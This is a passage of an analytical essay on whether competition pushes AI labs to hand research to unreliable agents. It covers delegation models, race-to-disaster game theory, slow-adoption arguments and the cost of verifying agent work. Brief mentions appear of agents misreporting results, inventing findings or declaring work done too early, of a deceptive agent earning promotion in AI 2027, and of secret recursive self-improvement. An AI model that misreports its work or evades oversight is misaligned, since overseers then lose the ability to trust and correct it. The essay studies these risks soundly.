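| Mistakes cost the lab four times as much (L = 16) | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| Delegation slows research (b = −1, r = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
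| Delegation slows research, but the labs believe b = 2 and r = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When mistakes do the lab more harm, it delegates only a quarter as much. This supports the view that unreliable agents will make labs hold back. But racing labs still delegate twice as much as would be best for them jointly, because that ratio is (b + r)/b, which does not depend on L.

Racing labs now delegate two and a half times society's optimum, down from four times, because each lab bears most of the damage itself. This is probably too optimistic, since agents that make more damaging mistakes inside a lab would presumably do more damage outside it too. If E also rises to 16, society's optimum falls to about 0.03, and racing labs again delegate four times that amount. They still delegate less than they did with reliable agents, and outsiders lose a quarter as much as they did originally.

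A race makes labs delegate less if agents slow them down. The value r combines how much a lead is worth with how delegation affects the lead. Since a lead is always worth something, r is negative when delegation makes a lab fall behind, for example because it has to spend weeks fixing its agents' mistakes. If b is negative too, the lab delegates nothing. If agents are cheaper than staff but slower, b might be 2 and r might be −1. With L at 4, a lab with a competitor then chooses a delegation level of 0.125, half of what it would choose without one.

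In the last row of the table, the labs choose 0.5 because they wrongly believe delegation speeds them up, and each gets a payoff of −1.5. If only one lab made this mistake and the other delegated nothing, the first would get −2 and its rival would gain 0.5. Competition should eventually lead a lab to correct the error, but the lab has to notice it first, and slow progress could have many other causes. The METR trial that Cotra cited, in which AI tools slowed software developers down, suggests that a lab could plausibly make this mistake.

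A tight race therefore leads labs to delegate more if they expect agents to speed them up, and less if they expect agents to slow them down. This makes the third step of the racing argument, that a lab which checks more than its rivals falls behind, more important than it looks. If labs stopped believing that step, the same competitive pressure would make them check more.

### Learning and changing leads

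In the two-lab model, the labs choose once and never find out how costly their agents' mistakes are. Real labs can start with low-risk work, see what goes wrong and adjust, and they can learn from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, to gain an advantage from being first, but can also make them wait while a rival experiments. Waiting probably makes less sense for research agents than for products, because a lab sees little of what happens when a competitor's agents fail in internal use.

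The model also has no leader or follower, and a lab's choice doesn't depend on how much its rival delegates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people behave this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step forward and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Falling behind led participants to make more unsafe moves, and their general appetite for risk couldn't explain all of their unsafe choices. Participants who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. The game had small stakes, so it is only weak evidence about people running companies.

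If labs do respond to each other, one careful lab could have more influence than the two-lab model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In the two-lab model, the same commitment would only hurt the lab that made it. Neither model can show which result is closer to the truth.

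### Disasters, trust and transparency

The term L × d² also treats every loss as one the lab can recover from. Some losses would end the race for everyone, so even selfish rivals share a reason to stop. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

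Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and try to explain the difficulty. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. While either is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. After both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop as long as the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and follow.

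Stopping is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues, until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens, even though both would rather stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by having each firm fear that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With a moderate amount, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

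More transparency doesn't always help. Faster news of a stop makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less risky to keep going until the other firm has visibly stopped. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, the firms may both stop immediately. If it takes one unit, they always race to disaster, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Firms with this little trust can stop only because the example assumes an extremely high risk of disaster, so the exact figures don't mean much.

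In *Import AI 468*, Clark reads the paper as an argument for sharing information between companies and verifying it, as in nuclear arms control. That seems right if such a system is fast and reliable. But slow disclosure could in principle be worse than none if it gives every lab an excuse to wait for the others.

Labs could also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the race can't be permanent, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows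 down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of the value it would have had from racing on. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would be better off if they slowed down together.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an informal agreement to go slowly. Rivals would find delegation even harder to monitor than capability. They can test a model once it is released, but they can't tell from the tests how many of the underlying experiments were checked by a person.

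## The argument that organizations adopt AI slowly

In the two-lab model, each lab works out how much delegation suits it and switches at once. Real organizations rarely change how they work so quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect this slowness to spread AI's economic effects over decades. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

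Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by calling it "normal" they don't mean its effects will be minor. They doubt that a sudden jump in AI's abilities would cause an equally sudden jump in what people do with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people shouldn't accept their view because a new model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough. So the rapid progress of AI models in 2026 doesn't refute their view by itself. Their view would be harder to defend if organizations had reorganized around AI just as rapidly.

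### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a coding agent. Adoption happens when a person, team or company decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies, laws and social norms to change.

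Invention depends on chips, money and researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. AI researchers have often lacked that willingness. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI.

Developers can innovate quickly when their systems can practice safely inside a computer. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round small enough to be safe.

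Adoption takes time because people have to learn new habits. OpenAI could release its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to every ChatGPT subscriber overnight. But almost a year later, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Diffusion can be even slower, because it often requires many parties to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the delay in modernizing it is enormously expensive.

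Narayanan renamed the last two stages "early adoption" and "adaptation" in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He claimed that adaptation takes decades and that it had not really begun even in software engineering, where people took up coding agents unusually early.

### Why a better tool isn't enough

Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He puts the middle layer at maybe a third of the work. If agents did that third a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast. To gain much more, even with a better model, a company has to reorganize how its people do the other two thirds, including who writes the specifications, who tests the product and who takes responsibility when it breaks.

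Employees also know much that nobody has written down. An experienced insurance clerk may know that one hospital always sends its bills late, but an agent won't find that in the office's documents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to collect such knowledge sector by sector, or company by company for complex tasks. Many organizations won't want to share sensitive records with an AI company, which slows adoption further.

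Organizations learn most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted sepsis well in the test data, but in a real ward it came too late to help. After a few experiences like that, a hospital has good reason to try the next tool on a small scale and watch it for a long time.

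Newer models don't necessarily shorten the trial period. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might complete the same 70% every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three tries out of ten, whatever the task. The benchmarks his team examined would give both agents the same score.

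### Forty years of electric factories

The main historical case in *AI as Normal Technology* comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did little for measured productivity until about 1920, even as they became common.

Before electricity, a factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned shafts, gears and belts that carried power through the building. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source, left everything else as it was, and gained little. Electricity let owners send power wherever they wanted it, so machines no longer had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners could then lay out the factory in the order of the work, as a production line. This required different buildings and new ways of training and hiring, and it gave workers more freedom over how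 they did their jobs. People in many industries had to experiment to find out which arrangements worked.

Factory owners were competing throughout this period. Competition gave them a reason to want the gains from electricity, but they still had to work out how to design a good electric factory. The racing argument tends to leave out this step. A lab may badly want agents to run its research and still not know how to organize the work so that it gets done faster.

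Still, one case can't settle how long AI adoption will take. A factory owner had to write off a sound steam-powered building to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a software team can reorganize within days if it knows what it wants. Speed also depends on who is adopting. Someone building a new factory in 1915 could start with a layout suited to electric power, and the AI labs are in a similar position because they are young companies that have developed alongside their own tools.

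### Counting users and counting hours

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the best figures came from August 2024. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which had been on the mass market for under two years. Personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was under one percentage point. This roughly fits David's account, in which electric motors became common before they raised productivity much.

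Surveys of particular professions also need careful reading. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that this includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption feels faster than they think it is. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and in the meantime they could learn about it at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually don't.

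These usage figures are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current AI use. They are also averages over all adults or all doctors, whereas software engineers adopted agents early. The labs are among the fastest adopters even within that group, and none of these surveys measures adoption there.

### Races to develop and races to deploy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless. They call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in history, and list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the examples. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the costs of accidents, which are the external cost in the two-lab model, until regulation shifted those costs onto the companies.

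Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy AI applications, because they think AI benefits and harms people mainly when it is used. Deployment also gives regulators and customers a chance to react. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these results.

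Their counterexample is social media. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to make the companies careful. It is much harder to trace a teenager's unhappiness to a particular feed than to identify the company whose car crashed.

Research agents seem closer to the social media case. If an agent introduces a subtle fault into a training method, the fault may show up months later in a model that hundreds of people and thousands of agents have worked on. When a lab gives research to agents, it is also deploying an AI application inside its own organization, even though the product is a new AI method. This makes it hard to apply the distinction that makes Narayanan and Kapoor fairly relaxed about races in development.

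They even accept a version of Cotra's dilemma. They write that if a person had to approve every action an AI took, the reviewer would end up rubber-stamping them, or a less safe competitor would win. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs, which don't require a person to check everything. They expect companies to want such controls, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

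Slow adoption could also calm a race indirectly. Narayanan rejects the idea that whoever first reaches an AI milestone will collect the economic rewards, because those rewards depend on years of adaptation by everybody else. If customers need years to make use of a new model, being three months ahead is worth less. If r, the value of getting ahead in the two-lab model, fell from 2 to 1, each lab would choose a delegation level of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

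But the labs' decisions depend on their own estimate of r. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and predict a century of progress in a few years. An executive who believes that will put a very high value on being first, even if hospitals and insurers turn out to adopt AI slowly.

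### The lab as a customer of its own product

Most of the obstacles that slow AI adoption at a hospital or an insurer are weaker inside an AI lab. The lab builds its own agents, so when they keep failing at a task, it can train the next model on those failures. It doesn't have to send confidential records to an outside supplier. Its staff understand agents as well as anyone does. The work is software, so a bad experiment usually wastes computing time without injuring anyone. And the lab doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how it runs experiments, whereas many medical devices need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

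Unwritten knowledge is still a problem in AI labs, but a smaller one than in most offices because so much of a lab's work is recorded in code, logs and messages. Costly errors are also still a problem, because a lab can't practice on its main training run, even though it can try a thousand ideas cheaply on small models.

There are signs that labs are getting results early. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the speedup. METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the study, removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

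Some defenders of the slow-adoption view don't apply it to AI labs. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticizes people for dismissing lawsuits, regulation, old computer systems and office culture with a "handwavy remark about 'competitive pressures'". The criticism is fair, but the essay applies it mainly to the spread of AI through industry, and less to models improving themselves.

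Other limits do apply to labs. Experiments need computing power, which adding agents doesn't increase. People need time to review the agents' work, and a person or another AI has to manage the agents. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* addresses this last limit, arguing that extra AI researchers help only to the extent that a lab can divide a project among them and combine the results. In the past, this mattered less than a shortage of researchers and equipment, but that might change if the number of AI researchers grew extremely fast.

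These limits would all slow research down, but they have different effects on the temptation to delegate too much. If every experiment waits a week for a free cluster, a lab gains nothing by skipping a day of checking in the meantime, so a shortage of chips weakens that temptation. A shortage of reviewers strengthens it, because review is the only one of these limits that a lab in a hurry can remove by itself, by deciding to review less.

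### Testing agents on open-ended research

*AI as Normal Technology* discusses AI research done by AI only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor thought self-improvement might speed up the invention of methods without limit, but that automation was more likely to increase gradually than to reach a single moment of takeoff. They have since examined the question much more closely.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the original researchers to judge the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

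In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe what went wrong when two agents attempted open-ended research. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed course again. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to their existing findings. They finished with hours left and more than half their AI usage budget unspent.

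Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two papers make a very small sample, that the judges knew an AI had written what they were reading, and that they themselves are known for a particular position in this debate. Still, the result contrasts with the Anthropic project in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap. Those agents had a score to improve, while the agents here had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer. If that difference explains the contrast, a lab could gain a lot from delegating work it can score and much less from delegating the choice of what to study.

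In a September 2026 note on the chart behind Anthropic's 26% figure, Narayanan set these failures aside because agents might soon overcome them. He mainly argued that delegating tasks is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write practically all their code but ship products only moderately faster. He expects agents to take over anything that people can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define work in between, so people would still set the pace.

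Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck and is glad about it, because he thinks they need this role to stay in control. But his prediction doesn't show that a lab will accept the bottleneck. He seems to see this difficulty, since he calls fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected that automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up, though not dramatically. Industries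 would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable.

Later evidence has counted against one of their shared expectations, that AI in this period wouldn't be able to work by itself for long. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three colleagues about an operating system that Google's agents had built, and acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

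They still disagreed about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a lab alone, because it will require long interaction with the real world, at the pace the world allows. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that a self-improvement loop would probably begin within two to ten years and produce models capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The slow-adoption argument is therefore weakest in the scenario that most concerns people worried about racing labs.

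The two groups had surprisingly similar views on what labs should do in the meantime. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including tech companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would consider handing over important decisions once there was rigorous evidence that the AI was safe.

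Both groups also thought it would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, for AI to improve rapidly in secret. Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect against that. A lab could develop several generations of research agents before releasing the first to customers, and surveys of how everyone else uses AI would show nothing unusual.

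## The argument that unreliable delegation does not pay

A lab can reorganize around agents faster than a hospital or an insurer can, but it may still have selfish reasons to limit its trust in them. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method works when it doesn't. The lab wastes computing power scaling the method up, its researchers plan their next experiments around a false result, and a rival that checked its own results pulls ahead. If unreliable delegation usually ends like this, even a lab that cares only about winning will limit its agents' research autonomy.

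This objection is to the claim that a lab which checks more than its rivals falls behind, the step in the racing argument that its supporters defend least. In the two-lab model, reversing that claim was enough to make rivalry reduce delegation.

### Earning a bigger job

Narayanan and Kapoor make the general case in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They accept that companies will always want to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, because people who specify tasks and check results slow an automated system down. But removing those people also makes the system harder to understand and control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the added risk to discourage companies from going too far.

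They also argue that an AI system has to do well in less important jobs before it is given an important one. In their example, someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned, so it would never get to make important decisions.

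A lab can put research agents through the same kind of trial. It can have an agent run small experiments for a few months and check how many of the results hold up before letting the agent change the main training run. Agents that misread instructions or invent results should mostly fail at this stage, when their mistakes do little damage.

The trial works less well on an agent that is competent but untrustworthy. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3's good record gets it promoted. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers already test for it, and that people can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it.

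Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that careless companies lose their place in the market is the self-driving car industry, where Waymo came out ahead of its less careful rivals, Cruise and Uber. Tesla, which has also deployed its cars aggressively, is a less clear example. Critics have often accused it of using its customers as testers, and it faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody knows yet how much this will hurt the company.

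Safety may well have helped cause these results, but we can't establish that from four companies, because a company with better engineers would probably have both fewer crashes and a better product. Cruise also fell behind because regulators took away its license, whereas an AI lab needs no license to run agents on its own computers, and outsiders may never hear that an agent spoiled an experiment. For such errors to discourage unreliable delegation, the lab has to discover them itself and be the one that suffers from them.

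### The price of an unnoticed error

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This figure allows a rough estimate of when delegation is worthwhile.

Take a task that a person could do in 3 hours, and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. A person spends half an hour checking the agent's work. If the check catches a failure, the person does the whole task by hand. One failure in ten gets past the check and later costs the lab D hours of its people's time. The expected cost of delegating the task has three parts:

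- Checking takes 0.5 hours every time.
- Redoing the failures that the check catches takes 0.54 × 0.9 × 3, or about 1.46 hours on average.
- Unnoticed failures cost 0.54 × 0.1 × D, or 0.054 × D hours on average.

The total is 1.96 + 0.054 × D hours, compared with 3 hours for doing the task by hand. So delegation saves time only if D is below about 19 hours, or roughly two and a half working days for one person.

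The half hour and the one in ten are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published figures for either. The calculation also leaves out computing costs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent costs.

Whether D is above or below 19 depends mostly on where the error ends up. A wrong chart that misleads one researcher for an afternoon wastes about four hours, while a bug in shared code wastes 40 hours if each of twenty colleagues loses two.

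If the check caught every failure, delegation would take 2.12 hours per task and save nearly an hour, however bad the failures would otherwise have been. If half the failures got through, the total would be 1.31 + 0.27 × D hours, and delegation would be worthwhile only if D was below about 6 hours. The fixed part falls from 2.12 to 1.31 hours because nobody redoes work they wrongly believe is fine. A manager who looked only at the hours spent on each task would therefore conclude that the team with the worse checks was more productive.

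Rare disasters make this harder to see. Suppose 99 out of 100 unnoticed errors waste one hour each, but the hundredth gets into a core model and wastes 3,000. The average loss per unnoticed error is then about 31 hours, so the lab should do this work by hand. But the serious error turns up only about once in 1,850 tasks, and until then the lab saves almost an hour on every task. A trial of 500 tasks would have about a three-in-four chance of missing it. So a lab could follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice by giving its agents an honest trial, and still promote them when it shouldn't.

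The limit on D also varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs but only 25% for complex coding on inference, the process of running a finished model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

| Kind of work | Agent's success rate | Expected cost in hours | Delegation pays while D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on training runs | 79% | 1.07 + 0.021 × D | 92 hours |
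| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 1.96 + 0.054 × D | 19 hours |
| Inference coding | 25% | 2.53 + 0.075 × D | 6 hours |

The limit of 92 hours is probably too high. If an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, its report looks like a report on a healthy run, so more than one failure in ten might go unnoticed. For inference coding, a check that took an hour instead of half an hour would make delegation a loss even if unnoticed errors did no harm.

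Assuming that a failed task must be started again makes delegation look worse than it is, because people often rescue a failing agent with some advice. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an hour of help fixed each failure that the check caught, delegating the 3-hour task would be worthwhile as long as D stayed below about 37 hours.

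A selfish lab's third option is to delegate the task without checking it. The lab then loses 0.54 × D hours, which is less than it would lose by delegating with a check whenever D is below about 4. In this example, the lab does best to skip the check when D is below that level, to delegate and check when D is between 4 and 19, and to have people do the work when D is higher. Self-interest therefore favors caution only to the extent that the lab expects unnoticed errors to do serious harm to the lab itself.

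### What developers believed about their own speed

A lab can make this calculation only if it knows roughly how much its agents help. The trial that Cotra cited suggests that people can misjudge this badly, even after weeks of using AI themselves.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers for METR who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

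The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked experts to predict the result. Those in economics expected savings of 39%, and those in machine learning expected 38%.

Checking the AI's work explains part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help.

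The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from people using early-2025 tools on million-line projects they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that newer models might soon speed up the same kind of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, although neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers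 from taking part.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the difference is real, developers had some idea of which work to hand over. That would give some support to the self-interest argument, which depends on labs being able to tell good delegation from bad.

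People may still overestimate the total benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suggests that people take on work that isn't very important because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both were exaggerating.

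A lab that relies on its researchers' impressions could therefore delegate too much by its own standard for a long time. It would do better to run its own trials, in which some teams work without agents for a month, but those teams lose more output as agents become more useful.

By late 2026 it was hard to argue that delegation slowed the labs down overall. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the estimated doubling, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI accounted for a speedup of about 1.7 times.

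Even if the estimate is right, it describes the average effect of everything Anthropic has delegated. A lab might gain a lot by having agents debug its code, lose a little by letting them interpret its experiments, and still come out well ahead. Whether a lab has delegated too much for its own good depends on the effect of handing over the least suitable work, which a company-wide speedup doesn't measure.

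### Work that is cheap to check

The verification cost is the time and money it takes to find out whether an agent's work is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat it as the main limit on what an economy can gain from agents. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying it to fall much less, because people have limited time and need experience to judge the work. They think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, all of which produce output that a user can judge in seconds.

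They divide work into four zones. The examples from AI research in this table are illustrative:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: making a program faster without changing its output | Runaway risk zone: judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: finding a new algorithm that a quick test can confirm | Pure tacit zone: sensing which line of research will matter in two years |

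*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a good account of which tasks are safe to delegate ("SWE" means software engineering). When a task is quick and easy to check, an agent can write tests, try a solution, see what fails and try again. It can make many poor decisions along the way and still succeed, because the tests expose most of them. Easy checking therefore saves people's time and makes the agent more likely to succeed.

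Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026, agents with a good setup had a 50% chance of completing such tasks if the tasks would take a person between a month and several years and didn't require many new ideas. For a 90% chance, the tasks had to be much shorter. In two large software projects, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after a person spent an hour or two on instructions. The code was poor, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early.

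Few tasks in AI research are this easy to check. Redwood Research lists some that are, such as building well-specified internal tools, testing prompts against a cheap benchmark, and writing a fast version of an experiment that the lab can compare with a slow version it already trusts. Speeding up a full-scale training run is often harder to check, because the lab may need another expensive run to find out whether the change did any harm. Most other research at the labs either is expensive to check or takes judgment to set up and interpret.

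Redwood Research found that poor judgment was the biggest obstacle when it tried to automate small safety research projects. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November 2026, includes new measurements of work of this kind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff could tell only because experts took the time to read the designs.

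Even where checking takes little effort, it can miss a lot. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. AI agents are also unreliable at many tasks they can sometimes do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra considered 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

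Some supervision is clearly worth the time it takes. Redwood Research expects large benefits from having a person spend 15 minutes a day giving agents tips, since the agents' mistakes are often obvious to someone who barely knows the project. A lab in a hurry would have good reason to do this.

But a lab may still delegate when checking takes a long time. Suppose that checking the 3-hour task takes two hours instead of half an hour. Delegating and checking now takes at least 3.46 hours, so the lab would do better to do the work by hand in 3 hours. Delegating it unchecked comes to 0.54 × D hours, which is better still if D is below about 5.6. Catalini and colleagues make the same point about the runaway risk zone, where they think competition will make it "privately rational" for companies to use work that nobody has verified.

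### Errors that the lab doesn't count

The self-interest argument holds only if the lab notices its agents' errors and those errors harm it enough that it changes its behavior. Critics can challenge both conditions.

Some errors stay hidden. A flaw in the training data might make a model slightly worse at everything, and the lab would have no better version to compare it with. Competition won't necessarily expose the flaw either. If every lab uses similar agents and loses 5% of its progress to similar mistakes, none falls behind the others or has an obvious reason to check the agents' work more.

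Labs can use agents to check other agents, which costs much less than using people. In the 3-hour example, a free and completely independent second check that also caught nine failures in ten would cut the share of unnoticed failures from 10% to 1%. Delegation would then be worthwhile until D reached about 166 hours. If the second checker missed exactly the same failures as the first, the limit would stay at 19 hours, and a lab that assumed the checks were independent would set it nearly nine times too high. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI produces false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

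Other errors do their harm later. A lab that believes the next year will decide the race may care less about an hour lost two years from now than an hour lost today. If it gives the later hour half the weight, the limit on D doubles to about 39 hours. Catalini and colleagues describe an even slower harm. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it themselves, so a company that gives all its beginners' work to agents will eventually have fewer experts who can check the agents' work. No single delegated task causes this shortage, and it may appear only after the company has come to depend on those experts.

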